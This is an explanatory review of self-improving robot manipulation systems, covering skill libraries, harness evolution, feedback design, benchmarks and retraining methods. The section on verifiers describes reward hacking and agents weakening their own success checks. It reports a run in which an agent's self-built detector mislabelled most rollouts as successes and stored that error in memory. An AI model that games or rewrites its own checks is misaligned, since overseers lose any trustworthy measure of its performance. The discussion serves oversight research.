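# Robots that improve their own manipulation skills, and how those changes can be checked and overseen

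## What is a self-improving robot, and which parts of it can change?

A self-improving robot is one whose control software changes based on the robot's own trials, without a person writing each change. Most of the work concerns manipulation, which means using a robot arm and gripper to move, insert, cut or assemble objects. In 2026 systems, much of the engineering is done by a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, reads the results and revises them. These systems are mostly research prototypes and do much of their practice in simulation.

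*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) sets four conditions for self-improvement: the system runs without people once they have set it up, it learns from attempts by its current version, its changes outlast the attempt, and the cycle repeats. The agent must also supply part of the loop itself, by choosing its goals, producing its own feedback or writing the updates. An arm that tries a second grasp after the first one slips does not meet this definition, because it keeps nothing from the second try once the task ends. Working systems often fail the first condition. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent learned to solve a real Rubik's Cube with two robot arms, but a person still scrambled the cube and reset the scene between episodes.

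### A bottle, a bin and a failed attempt

Suppose a robot arm with a camera must put a bottle in a bin. The robot's policy is whatever turns the camera images into movements. It may be a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes the images and the instruction "put the bottle in the bin" and outputs movements. It may also be a program, typically in Python, written by a coding agent. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for testing such programs, describes the trade-off between the two. VLAs do well at contact-rich work such as folding shirts, but they are hard to interpret and need more data and retraining to cope with new surroundings. Programs are easier to interpret, but until recently they took a skilled engineer a long time to write.

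The program calls primitives, which are basic functions that people supply. Some are low-level, such as one that finds the pixels matching a phrase like "plastic bottle" and another that works out the joint angles needed to bring the gripper to a given pose. Others do far more, like the early function that stacked a whole list of objects in order with one call. Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models and found that success fell as they removed human design from the primitives. A robot's success rate therefore partly reflects what people built into its primitives.

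Once the agent has code that finds, grips and lifts the bottle, it can save that code as a named skill. A skill can also be a written procedure or a trained policy. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of skills in language-model agents, defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). For the bottle, C is the condition under which the skill applies (an upright bottle is in view), π is the procedure, T is the condition for stopping (the bottle has left the table, or three tries have failed), and R is the name and parameters other programs use to call the skill. A skill can run again, unlike a plan, which serves one task, or a stored observation, which records what happened.

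The skill library is the store of skills that the system draws on in later tasks. In an example from *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework and benchmark for agents that improve robots, the language model Kimi-k3 wrote a program without a library that lined up the gripper wrongly on a banana and failed in all ten test scenes. With a library, the model called a skill from an earlier banana task, which finds the fruit's long axis and pinches across it, and the program succeeded in all ten.

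The policy is surrounded by a harness and a verifier. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, feedback and rules. The verifier is anything that returns a verdict on a behaviour: a person, a rule, a proof tool or another model. Here it could be a rule that checks whether the bottle's outline lies inside the bin's in the camera image.

Now the arm makes its first rollout, one recorded attempt at the task, and fails. It gripped the bottle by the neck, most of the bottle hung below the gripper, and the base struck the rim of the bin. The failure shows at the bin although the mistake happened at the table. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, treat this as a basic difference from debugging software, where an error message often points close to the faulty line. They write the loop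 as

πₖ₊₁ = A(πₖ, fₖ, {(πⱼ, fⱼ)} for all j < k)

where πₖ is the current policy, fₖ is the feedback report on its runs, and the last term is the record of earlier policies and their reports. From these the agent A produces the next policy.

### Five things that can change

The formula leaves open what the agent edits. There are five candidates, and they leave a person with very different evidence afterwards.

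The agent could retrain the VLA, which would change its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. In one mode of SEAR, an agent collects rollouts from teacher programs, selects some of those rollouts, and uses them to further train an existing VLA, π0.5. A person could later review the rollouts, read the training settings, and run the old and new networks on the same scenes. They would learn almost nothing from comparing the weights themselves, since no single number stands for "hold the bottle lower".

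Changes to the code of a skill are the easiest to read. If the old function grasped a bottle by the neck and the new one grasps it at half its height, comparing the two files shows the change in a line or so. Wang and colleagues also note that no language model runs while such a program controls the arm, so people can replay and re-grade exactly the same policy without the agent. They still need rollouts to find out whether grasping at half height also suits a wine glass.

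The agent can also leave the code unchanged and write a note saying that tall objects hit the rim when held near the top, so they should be gripped in the middle. This third category, written memory and instructions, overlaps with the second because much of what researchers call a skill is text. An entry in ASPIRE's library contains the signs of a failure, the situation where the advice applies, the repair and sometimes a sketch of code. Later agents read the entry as guidance, and people can read it too.

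*Self-Evolving Embodied Agents via Skill-Harness Evolution* (2026) shows an agent's instructions before and after evolution for ESI-Bench, a test in which the agent gathers views of a scene and then answers. The original instructions told the agent in generic terms to collect enough evidence. The evolved version adds, among other things, that it should look for observations that could refute its current hypothesis. The effect of such a sentence on behaviour is harder to see than the change in wording, because a language model has to interpret the sentence and may act differently each time it reads it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a study of software agents, addresses this by also running a null change, in which nothing is altered, and counting only effects larger than the noise measured there.

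The fourth part that can change is the harness or the training code. In the ESI-Bench case, the original harness kept the five most recent views, even if they were uninformative; the final one keeps selected earlier evidence and detects when the agent repeats itself. In the bottle example, a harness that passes on only the last image would hide the bad grip, and the agent might rewrite it to save the image from the moment the gripper closed. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite the code that trains the robots' policies. The agents share their versions through Git, which records every revision, so a person can read the full history. But a new training rule affects the arm only through the weights it produces, so a person has to test the resulting policy to find out what the rule did.

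The remaining parts that can change are the verifier and the safety limits, which restrict where and how the arm may move. Suppose the agent changes the verifier's test for success from "the bottle's outline lies inside the bin's" to "the bottle is no longer on the table". A bottle on the floor would then count as a success. This edit is as easy to read as any other code change, but a person needs to inspect both versions of the test and their results on the same recorded rollouts, because the success rates from before and after the edit don't measure the same thing.

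Researchers draw the boundaries in other ways too. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts systems by what changes, when, how and where. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* defines an agent as its weights, system prompt, tool descriptions and skills, and treats the verifier as separate. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (2026) includes both self-evaluation and the robot's hardware among the things that may evolve. For oversight, the most important disagreement is over whether the verifier is one of the parts that can change.

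### Why a changed verifier is a different matter

After any of the first four changes, a person can still use the same check as before to see whether the bottle ends up in the bin more often. Changing the check itself removes this basis for comparison. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) separates the system that carries out the task from the procedure that improves it, and places verification inside the procedure. Since the procedure can also change, a revised verifier may approve updates by its own new standard. Accepting more updates doesn't show that the verifier is better. Only an independent evaluation, with a criterion from outside the improvement loop, can show that.

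Even a verifier that never changes is a weak point. *Veritas* (2026), which concerns software agents, observes that self-improvement loops use the verifier's verdict to select each next version, so if the verifier has a flaw, the loop optimises for that flaw. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well with the verifier without doing what it was meant to measure. A loop that can also edit the verifier can raise its score more directly by making the check easier. This doesn't require an intention to cheat. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's tests can share a mistaken assumption with the policy they test, in which case they miss the mistake. In its experiments, agents could raise their own validation score without improving the policy that went into use.

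SEAR includes a simulated manipulation condition in which the agent had no outside judge and had to build its own success detector. In one run, the agent calibrated its detector on sixteen episodes, only three of them failures, and in all three the object happened not to have moved. The detector then labelled 699 later rollouts as successes, and 91% of those labels were wrong. Because these labels also determined when to stop, 637 rollouts ended without another attempt at the grasp. The agent also saved the label in memory as a fact for later sessions. That run scored 4.6% overall, against 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same set-up but without that detector. The gap in scores may be partly luck, since there were only three runs and identical set-ups in SEAR often score far apart, but the 91% figure doesn't depend on that comparison.

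Barring agents from touching the verifier altogether is difficult because each new task needs a check, and somebody has to write it. *Veritas* calls a coding agent the most straightforward way to do this at scale. In Xiao and colleagues' system, agents build the verifier, the reset routine and the safety limits for a task with feedback from people. These parts then become fixed interfaces that the agents can use but not alter while they improve the policy. Whether a rising score reflects real improvement depends more on who may change the check during this loop than on who wrote it.

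### Frozen models and robots that still change

Many descriptions of these systems mention a frozen language model, one whose weights stay the same, but the robot's behavior can still change. Wang and colleagues tested the language model GPT-5.6-sol, with identical weights, in three conditions on RoboLab, a set of 105 cluttered simulated tasks. It succeeded on 46.9% of trials without a library, 42.4% with the library it had built itself, and 60.6% with a library written by another model, Claude Opus 5. Someone who approved only the language model would therefore have approved all three versions of the robot, despite their different success rates.

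A robot can also improve by having its language model retrained. CaP-X includes both an agent that gathers skills without training and a variant in which reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, updates the coding model. In SEAR's training mode, a frozen language model retrains a separate VLA, so a robot with one frozen model can still be changing another.

The timing of changes matters as much as which parts change. A system that improves during development practises and changes, then stops changing before anyone relies on it. In *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), for example, the agent revises its skills and written lessons in a practice scene, and both become read-only for the test. Only this stored knowledge is frozen, because the agent still uses feedback from each unseen test scene to adapt its program. SEAR's simulation tests are stricter because they freeze the whole policy, which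 a separate judge then grades on starting positions the agent never saw.

Wang and colleagues argue that robots need to be able to improve themselves because, after deployment, they will meet objects and conditions nobody prepared them for, with no engineer there to rewrite their programs. The drawback is that a test result applies only to the version tested. If the arm passes its tests in March with the mid-height grip and rewrites its notes in April after a run of sticky bottles, the March result doesn't show how well it works with the new notes.

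### History

*Code as Policies* (2022) used a language model to write robot programs from perception and control functions. Fu and colleagues point out that these functions were high-level and tuned by hand, which made it hard to tell how much of the success was due to the model. *Voyager* (2023) added a growing library of code. Its agent, which played Minecraft, proposed increasingly difficult tasks, checked its own success and saved the code that worked. In *Eureka* (2023), the model wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour in training, and revised it using training statistics from thousands of simulated rollouts a minute. Xiao and colleagues stress that trials in these earlier systems required almost no resources, and that real robots were used only at the end, if at all. Agents from 2026 run the whole loop of attempt, diagnosis, change and retest. ASPIRE uses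 it to build a skill library, and ENPIRE uses it to retrain policies on physical arms.

### The simulated benchmarks

Most published success rates come from a few simulated test sets:

- LIBERO-Pro varies the wording, objects, layout or goal of the household tasks in an older set, LIBERO, so that a memorised solution fails.
- Robosuite covers one-arm and two-arm manipulation, from lifting a cube to handing an object from one arm to the other.
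- BEHAVIOR-1K has long household tasks in which the robot must also drive around, for example to find and pick up a radio.
- RoboCasa, in its 2026 version RoboCasa365, is a large simulation framework for training and comparing general-purpose robots.

Papers that report results on the same benchmark may use different sets of tasks. SEAR uses 160 LIBERO-Pro tasks, CaP-X includes 130, and ASPIRE reports on 80. ASPIRE's figures for BEHAVIOR-1K come from two tasks.

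## How does an agent write and keep its own robot skills?

ASPIRE, which NVIDIA built with four universities, assigns each task to a coding agent that repeatedly attempts it, diagnoses what went wrong, repairs its program and tests again. A coordinating agent chooses the next task and decides which repairs enter the skill library. Agents on different tasks don't see each other's conversations or recordings, so they can share what they learn only through the library. Lu and colleagues chose this arrangement so each agent can use its limited context for its own program and failure.

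### Finding the fault

In one BEHAVIOR-1K task, a simulated household robot must drive to a radio and pick it up. On an early attempt it found the radio but never got close. An agent that knew only that the task had failed could not have determined whether the cause was a bad camera reading, a blocked route or a poor grasp.

ASPIRE's execution engine, the software that runs the agent's programs on the robot, logs every call to a perception, planning, grasping or control primitive. Each log entry holds the call's inputs and outputs, any error, and images from just before and after the call. The agent chooses which entries to open. It doesn't receive full video because too many images can distract it from the call that went wrong.

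In the radio log, the perception call had returned a position for the radio, so the robot had seen it, but calls to the navigation function had repeatedly returned planning errors. The agent checked the destinations and found them within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the margin that the route planner keeps clear to avoid collisions. It left the perception and grasping code alone and wrote a routine that tries destinations at other angles around the radio. Lu and colleagues report that the robot then drove to a side it could reach, located the radio again and picked it up.

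One experiment removed parts of the system to measure what the engine contributes, using 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks and the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The model succeeded on 14% of trials when it wrote each program in one go from 15 example programs. It reached 62% with the engine, and 72% when it could also search over several programs. The agent with the engine could also retry its programs and use the skill library, so the 48-point gain is not due to the log alone.

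### From a repair to a library entry

ASPIRE stored only a general repair from the radio program: if planning errors recur near an obstacle because the destinations fall inside the obstacle's safety margin, try other directions of approach, then look again before grasping. An agent whose robot must fetch a can from beside a wall could use the same advice. Other entries cover how to word a query to the object detector, where to grip an object, or how to investigate a certain kind of failure. The developers did not set these categories in advance.

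A repair has to pass a check before it enters the library. The agent that made it reports the failure, the fix and the part that might be useful elsewhere. A new agent then receives the proposed skill, attempts the original task on some of its scenes, and notes which pieces of the skill's advice are sound, defective or untested. The coordinator checks that the skill uses only permitted functions and admits it only if the new agent reproduced the success.

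This check guards against keeping a fix that worked once by luck, but it happens only once, on the task the skill came from. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that entries may later become stale, redundant or misleading for a new task. They propose that future systems re-test old entries, delete poor ones and rank entries by relevance to the current task.

### Searching over several programs

An agent that keeps repairing one program can get stuck on a bad approach. If the program lifts a plate that it should push, better grip angles won't help. So ASPIRE also uses evolutionary search, in which the agent writes several different programs, keeps the best ones and writes new programs based on them.

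In round i, the agent writes K programs, Pᵢ¹ to Pᵢᴷ, drawing on the library, the three best programs so far and the logs of earlier failures. The engine runs each program k on a small set of practice scenes and gives it a score rᵢᵏ. The top program of the round replaces the current best program, whose score is r\*, only if

maxₖ rᵢᵏ > r\*

The search stops when r\* reaches a set threshold or the agent has used up its rounds. The engine then runs the winner once on test scenes not used in the search.

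A program that does well on a few practice scenes can still do badly elsewhere. On a task of putting a bowl on a plate, the best candidates from successive rounds scored 62%, 60%, 60%, 18% and 86% on the test scenes. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system used another 15 scenes to make the final choice between the repaired program and the search's program, and it sometimes chose wrongly. In one bowl task, it kept a program that scored 8% on the test scenes, although the search had produced one that scored 84%.

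### Results in simulation

Lu and colleagues have the agent practise on 15 scenes per LIBERO-Pro task, then test it on 50 new ones. The numbers are 25 and 100 for Robosuite, and 10 and 25 for BEHAVIOR-1K. The test scenes are new arrangements of tasks the agent has already practised, so high scores mainly show that a skill works in new layouts.

ASPIRE's main baseline is CaP-Agent0, the agent that Fu and colleagues released with CaP-X. CaP-Agent0 has a fixed skill library, compares images to see what its actions changed, and writes a new program for each test scene. On the 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks, ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72%, CaP-Agent0 18% and the VLA π0.5 13%. CaP-Agent0 had the advantage of retrying during the test, but only ASPIRE had practised the same task beforehand, so the gap reflects practice as well as the design of the loop.

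ASPIRE's advantage varied by task. In Robosuite, it succeeded on 92% of handovers between two arms, compared with 20% for CaP-Agent0. But it was slightly worse at lifting an object with two arms (71% against 74%) and succeeded only 9% of the time at assembling a nut. On the radio task, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 56% for CaP-Agent0 and 36% for a program written by human experts.

The paper and its project page, NVIDIA's *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, give different counts of LIBERO-Pro tasks. The paper reports results for 60 tasks in three groups (Object, Goal and Spatial), or 80 with 20 longer tasks included. The 72% figure is for the 60 tasks, while the best-known result, 99% with the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, is for all 80. The project page gives 160 tasks for both sets, which doesn't match the paper's task-by-task results. The page also lists Claude Opus 5.5 as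 not evaluated on BEHAVIOR-1K, but the paper reports 100% for that model on the two household tasks.

Much of the rise from 72% to 99% comes from the language model. Without search or skills carried between tasks, success on the ten Goal tasks with moved objects ranged from 15% for GPT-6 Luna to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5. Stronger models also found different solutions. When a robot had to put a book under a low shelf, Claude Opus 4.6 kept carrying the book above the cabinet and never succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of trials. The human demonstrator had instead tilted the book and slid it in by hand.

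The library made less difference on these familiar tasks. Lu and colleagues also ran the ten Goal tasks with a library that carried over from task to task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.2% without the library and 97.0% with it. GPT-6 Astra improved from 94.4% to 97.0%, and Claude Opus 5 from 90.6% to 97.0%. All of Claude Opus 5's gain came from one task, pushing a plate to the stove, where its score rose from 14% to 88%. In a separate case study, the same model scored 0% on that task, so a single run is weak evidence about the library.

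### Does the library help with new tasks?

A better test of the library uses tasks on which the agent has not practised. Lu and colleagues built a library from 90 short household tasks and then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 20 longer LIBERO-Pro tasks. The model wrote one program per task, with no debugging. Success rose with the size of the library:

| Tasks behind the library | Success on the 20 longer tasks |
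|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% |
| 25 | 13.7% |
| 50 | 21.5% |
| 90 | 30.5% |

CaP-Agent0 scored 3.8% on the same tasks, hence the paper's headline comparison of 31% with 4%. The first row of the table is more useful because it shows that ASPIRE with an empty library did about as well as CaP-Agent0, so the gain very likely comes from the stored skills.

A larger library did not help every task. In one version of a task that involved putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, the success rate was 78% with no library, 2% with the 50-task library and 70% with the full one. The success rate for placing mugs on two plates, in the version with a changed instruction, fell from 28% with the 25-task library to 0% with the full one. Success rates for putting a bowl in a drawer and a mug in a microwave stayed at 0% throughout. Each figure comes from a single program, so some of the swings may be due to chance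 in how the model wrote it. They are also consistent with Lu and colleagues' warning that some entries can mislead the agent.

Skills learned on later tasks can also help with earlier ones. After Claude Opus 5 had worked through the longer tasks, the coordinator let it return to five tasks it had done poorly on, now with the complete library. Success across all 20 tasks rose from 74.6% to 82.2%, mostly because of two drawer tasks that had been at 0%. But the agent also did more debugging on the second visit, so the gain can't be attributed to the library alone.

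### Moving to real robots

Working on the 60 shorter LIBERO-Pro tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 took 10,555 simulated rollouts and about $650 in model fees. A laboratory would struggle to run that many attempts on a physical arm, so Lu and colleagues tested whether skills from simulation could shorten the work on a real two-armed robot. The simulated robot was a different type with different control functions, so the agent (GPT-5.5) couldn't just copy the code. It used the old skills as advice and debugged new programs on the real robot.

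| Real task | Tokens without skills | Tokens with skills | Success without skills | Success with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bowl on plate | 8.7 million | 5.1 million | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Lift soda can | 61.9 million | 6.6 million | 13/20 | 19/20 |
| Open and push drawer | 334.9 million | 81.7 million | 0/20 | 11/20 |

Work is measured here in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, counted up to the first successful program or until the budget ran out. The agent used fewer tokens with the skills on all three tasks. The researchers picked these three skills to match the three tasks, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would find a useful skill in a large library by itself.

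In the Rubik's Cube experiment, GPT-6 Astra learned on the real robot. A person supplied general rules and a list of likely failures. The agent turned the cube to see every face, got a list of moves from an ordinary solving program, and worked out how to make each turn with two soft grippers. It saved what it learned as text, such as how to hold two layers still while turning the third, or how to recover when the cube slips.

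The first episode ended after about 51 minutes with the cube unsolved and three turns completed. The second solved the cube in 39 minutes with five turns, and the third in 77 minutes with 25. Time per turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 and then to 3, and the model cost per turn fell from $16.85 in the first episode to $2.89 in the third. Part of this fall came from spreading the work that every episode includes, such as inspecting the faces, over 25 turns instead of three. Lu and colleagues also ran all three episodes in one session, where the agent could still see the earlier conversation, and they ran no comparison without the written skills. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the skills from that of the conversation.

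On the real robot, a successful control command confirms only that the arm made the movement, so the agent has to judge from camera images whether the task is complete. Lu and colleagues list reliable success detection, safe resets, safety monitoring and calibration among the things that ASPIRE still needs before it can learn in the real world without people.

The ASPIRE paper also lists the fixed set of primitives as a limitation. A fixed set makes debugging easier and safer but restricts what the robot can learn. If a task needs a kind of sensing or control that the primitives don't offer, the agent must find a clumsy substitute or wait for a person to add a function. For example, ASPIRE can combine "find object" and "move gripper" in new ways, but it can't add a sense of touch.

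### Keeping advice instead of programs

An agent can also build a library of skills before anyone gives it a task. It plays in simulation and saves the code that works. The library is then frozen, and the agent uses it for later tasks. Its contents depend on what the agent chose to try, whereas ASPIRE's library grows out of failures on a given list of tasks.

*Embodied-Harness* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves the harness around a model without changing the model's weights. The system has two agents, both running on GPT-6 Astra in the main experiments. The Actor controls the robot step by step with five kinds of command: move, rotate, point, operate the gripper and return home. After each attempt, the Reflector looks through the recording for the cause of any failure.

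The Reflector assigns each diagnosis to one of five categories, such as a bad grip, a mistaken location or a failure to keep track of progress. It then writes guidance about what to do differently and when. The harness changes according to

Hₖ₊₁ = Update(Hₖ, ΔGₖ, Eₖ)

where Hₖ is the harness in attempt k, ΔGₖ is the new guidance, and Eₖ is the memory of earlier attempts. Part of this memory belongs to one task, and part holds lessons that may apply to others. The next attempt is the first trial of the new guidance. By contrast, the related system RoboRSI keeps a change to its harness only after a re-evaluation supports it.

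The system scored 82.4% without demonstrations on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with varied surroundings. RoboDawn, an earlier agent that uses the same model and the same kinds of command, scored 53.2% without demonstrations and 73.6% with one per task. Fan and colleagues also report 76.7% on a benchmark of spatial reasoning and long tasks, 94.4% on one that tests memory, and 96.7% on three tasks with a real arm.

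The Actor chooses each movement as it goes, so there is no finished program for a person to inspect beforehand or replay. Most of ASPIRE's simulation tests do have such a program.

| System | What changes | Who judges success | Real robot | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE, by Lu and colleagues | Programs and a library of written skills | The simulator; the agent itself in the Rubik's Cube runs | Yes, four tasks | 99% on 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks; 31% on 20 unseen longer tasks with an older model |
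| CaP-Agent0, by Fu and colleagues | A new program for each scene, with a fixed library | The simulator | Not in this comparison | 18% on 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks; 4% on the 20 longer ones |
| Embodied-Harness, by Fan and colleagues | Written guidance in the harness | The task outcome gives the verdict; the Reflector diagnoses the cause | Yes, three tasks | 82.4% on 50 RoboTwin tasks |

The percentages come from different tasks and language models, so comparing them doesn't show which system is best. Unlike ENPIRE, none of the three retrains a neural network.

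### Testing the parts of the loop separately

A complete system such as ASPIRE combines a model, supplied skills, feedback and an order of practice, so it is hard to tell what each part contributes. Chen and colleagues varied these four parts while keeping the improvement loop the same. Their study covered nine simulated tasks, 631 experimental configurations and about 28,000 rollouts. It cost roughly $70,000 in computing and $36,500 in language-model fees.

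Five of the tasks come from VABAR, a benchmark for industrial-style manipulation: hanging a wrench on a hook, dropping two syringes into a disposal box, fitting a gear, inserting a USB-C plug, and threading a cable past two pegs into a port. In each round, the agent's program ran on four training scenes, and the agent saw a report on those runs only. The harness used five validation scenes to help decide when to stop and which version to keep. The result was measured on ten further scenes. The simulator applied a fixed success rule for each task, which the agent's program could not call.

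#### The language model

Several models wrote first programs of similar quality and then improved by very different amounts. Each received the same general skills and scripts from a human-written solution. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting began at 45% and reached 74% after two rounds of feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 also began at 45% but reached only 46%, and GPT-6 Astra went from 43% to 48%. Claude Opus 5.5 started highest, at 67%, and reached 77%. The human-written programs scored 82%.

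Chen and colleagues conclude that writing a program and repairing it are separate abilities. A test that scored only first attempts would not have shown the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. More reasoning didn't always help, since Claude Opus 5 did better at its second-highest reasoning setting (81%) than at its highest.

These figures are somewhat generous. The score after two rounds is the best result on the ten measuring scenes up to that point, so it cannot fall even if the latest repair made the program worse. Repairs often did make programs worse. Across the whole study, the harness undid the agent's recent edits about 12 times per 100 sessions, most often because success on the training scenes had fallen.

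The ranking of models also depends on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra barely improved here, but it reached 98% on the 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks in ASPIRE. ASPIRE used different tasks and let its agents do much more debugging than is possible in two rounds.

#### The supplied skills

To find out how models use supplied skills, Chen and colleagues traced every line of the first programs to its source. Claude Opus 5 wrote 24% of its lines itself and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 18%. Four models that wrote only 4–7% new code ended with scores between 44% and 48%. Chen and colleagues suggest that expert skills limit weaker models to what the library already contains, while stronger models build on them. This correlation comes from a handful of models that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that a weak model would do better if it wrote more of its own code.

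Much of the apparent skill in the first programs came from the human scripts. Chen and colleagues left these scripts out of the feedback experiments because early programs had copied them. Without the scripts, Claude Opus 5's first programs succeeded on only 3% of trials, compared with 45% in the model comparison, where it had them. The two experiments also differ slightly in other ways, but the gap is large.

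Some runs hid the code of the general skills or removed those skills. In these runs, programs crashed about seven times per 100 sessions during a short trial before scoring, compared with 0.5 times in the feedback experiments, where the agent could read the code. The agents fixed all of these crashes once they saw the error message. Readable examples therefore seem to help agents call functions correctly, apart from any strategy the examples contain.

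#### Feedback

In the feedback experiments, Chen and colleagues started every condition from the same first programs and changed only the report the agent received. One comparison varied whether the report described the whole attempt, each movement, or each step with a purpose, such as finding the ring of the wrench.

| Report on | Average | Wrench | Syringes | Gear | USB-C | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
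| First program, no feedback | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Whole episode | 25% | 7% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 17% |
| Each movement | 36% | 45% | 55% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Each purposeful step | 52% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 20% | 27% |

The wrench task shows why it matters how a report divides up an episode. The arm missed the hook because an earlier estimate of the ring's position was wrong. Agents with whole-episode reports kept changing the final reach, since the miss happened there. A report on each movement leaves out perception and other steps that move nothing, while a report on each purposeful step includes them. ASPIRE's log also records what every perception call returned.

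On the syringe task, by contrast, whole-episode reports gave the best result. The cause is already clear when a syringe is lying across the opening of the box. Extra detail is useful when the cause comes well before the visible failure.

The content of the report also affected success. Reports that gave only the outcome and any error messages led to 19% success. Adding the positions of objects in room coordinates raised this to 30%. When the report described the same scene relative to the objects, for example how far the gripper was from the middle of the wrench, success reached 40%. Naming functional parts such as the ring and the hook raised it to 52%. An agent could have calculated the relative positions from the room coordinates, but it often failed to. Cable routing, however, did best with outcome-only reports.

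Agents also needed to know what counted as success. In an early USB-C run, the plug sat properly in the socket but the attempt scored zero because the gripper was still holding it. The report didn't explain this rule. After the researchers added it to the instructions, all four attempts in the next round succeeded.

Even with good feedback, the repairs tended to be narrow. A 150 mm syringe has to pass through a 55 mm opening, so the robot must turn it upright without hitting anything. The human-written program keeps a model of the surrounding obstacles and treats the syringe as part of the moving arm. None of the agents built such a model without the human scripts, and 17 of 19 first programs carried or released the syringe flat over the opening. In response to feedback, the agents added fixed clearances, safe heights and retries. These fixes can work in the scenes the agent has seen, but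 they don't give the robot a way to avoid an obstacle in a new place.

#### The order of practice

In the last part of the study, Chen and colleagues tested a curriculum, meaning a planned order of practice. Some agents first received the exact positions of objects from the simulator and later had to rely on cameras, while others used cameras throughout. The comparison covered four longer household and assembly tasks and three of the VABAR tasks.

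Average success was 52% with the curriculum and 46% without it, but the effect varied widely by task. The curriculum raised success from 2% to 86% on the threading task, and it also helped with making coffee, tidying a mug and inserting the USB-C plug. It lowered success from 63% to 16% on hanging the wrench and from 62% to 33% on the kitchen task. Excluding threading, the averages would be about 47% with the curriculum and 54% without it.

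The explanation is that the agents kept their programs from the first phase, which relied on exact positions and usually had fewer checks and recovery steps. When cameras replaced the exact data, agents patched these programs but rarely reorganised them. The programs grew from 12.0 to only 12.7 skills on average, while those that used cameras from the start ended with 16.1. In the kitchen task, the agent had settled on a grip that needed more precision than the cameras could provide.

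#### How far the results reach

A gear or USB-C program usually solved either all ten test scenes or none, so the score mostly shows how many programs worked at all. In the cable task, six of the ten test cables were more curved than any in training. The final programs got the cable into the port in 24% of those six scenes, compared with 55% of the other four, and practice had not narrowed the gap. The port was also at a different angle in those six scenes, so curvature may not be the only cause.

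The five VABAR tasks come from the benchmark's easiest level, with uncluttered scenes and fairly simple movements. Of the test cases that the human-written programs solved, the agent's first programs alone solved 7.3%. Adding better feedback, repeated repair, human scripts and stronger models left 4.1% unsolved. Chen and colleagues did not test real robots or feedback from people during the loop.

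## How do robots retrain themselves from their own trials?

A coding agent can repair a program by editing the line that sets the wrong grip. A VLA needs further training on examples, and a robot's failed trials make poor examples because they don't show which movements would have worked.

In RECAP, PLD and DGAC, a robot learns from its own trials using a training procedure that people designed. In ENPIRE, coding agents also rewrite the training procedure.

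### Labelling good and bad movements

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence for training a VLA on its own attempts. The robot tries a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. The failures, successes and corrections join the original human demonstrations in one dataset.

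A label for the whole attempt doesn't single out the movement that caused a failure, such as the bad grip on the bottle. RECAP therefore uses a second network, the value function, which estimates from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty, so the value V of a moment on a successful attempt is minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage A of a movement shows whether things went better or worse than this forecast:

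A = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, oₜ is the robot's observation at that step, and n is the number of steps in the movement being evaluated. Suppose the value function predicts 40 more steps as the gripper reaches the bottle, so V = −40. Ten steps later, the robot holds the bottle by the neck and the prediction has risen to 60 steps, so V = −60. The advantage is −10 − 60 + 40 = −30. If the robot had gripped the bottle in the middle and the prediction had fallen to 25 steps, the advantage would have been −10 − 25 + 40 = +5.

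RECAP turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label and trains the VLA on all the data, good and bad. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ −log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ; θ) − α log π(aₜ | Iₜ, oₜ, ℓ; θ) ]

where Iₜ = 1 if A > ε, and 0 otherwise.

E is the average over the dataset. The policy π gives the probability of the recorded action aₜ, given the observation oₜ and the instruction ℓ. Iₜ is the label, ε is a threshold chosen for each task, and α is the weight on the second term. The first term trains the network to reproduce recorded actions without information about whether they were good. The second trains it to reproduce them with the label included in the input, as the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". On the robot, the label is set to positive, so the network produces the kind of movement associated with good outcomes. The researchers left the label out of some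 training examples at random instead of tuning α.

Expert corrections always get the positive label, whatever their advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but note that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Corrections mainly help fix large mistakes. They do little for subtler qualities such as speed, which the robot improves through its own attempts.

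The results cover folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the two hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, training on the robot's experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

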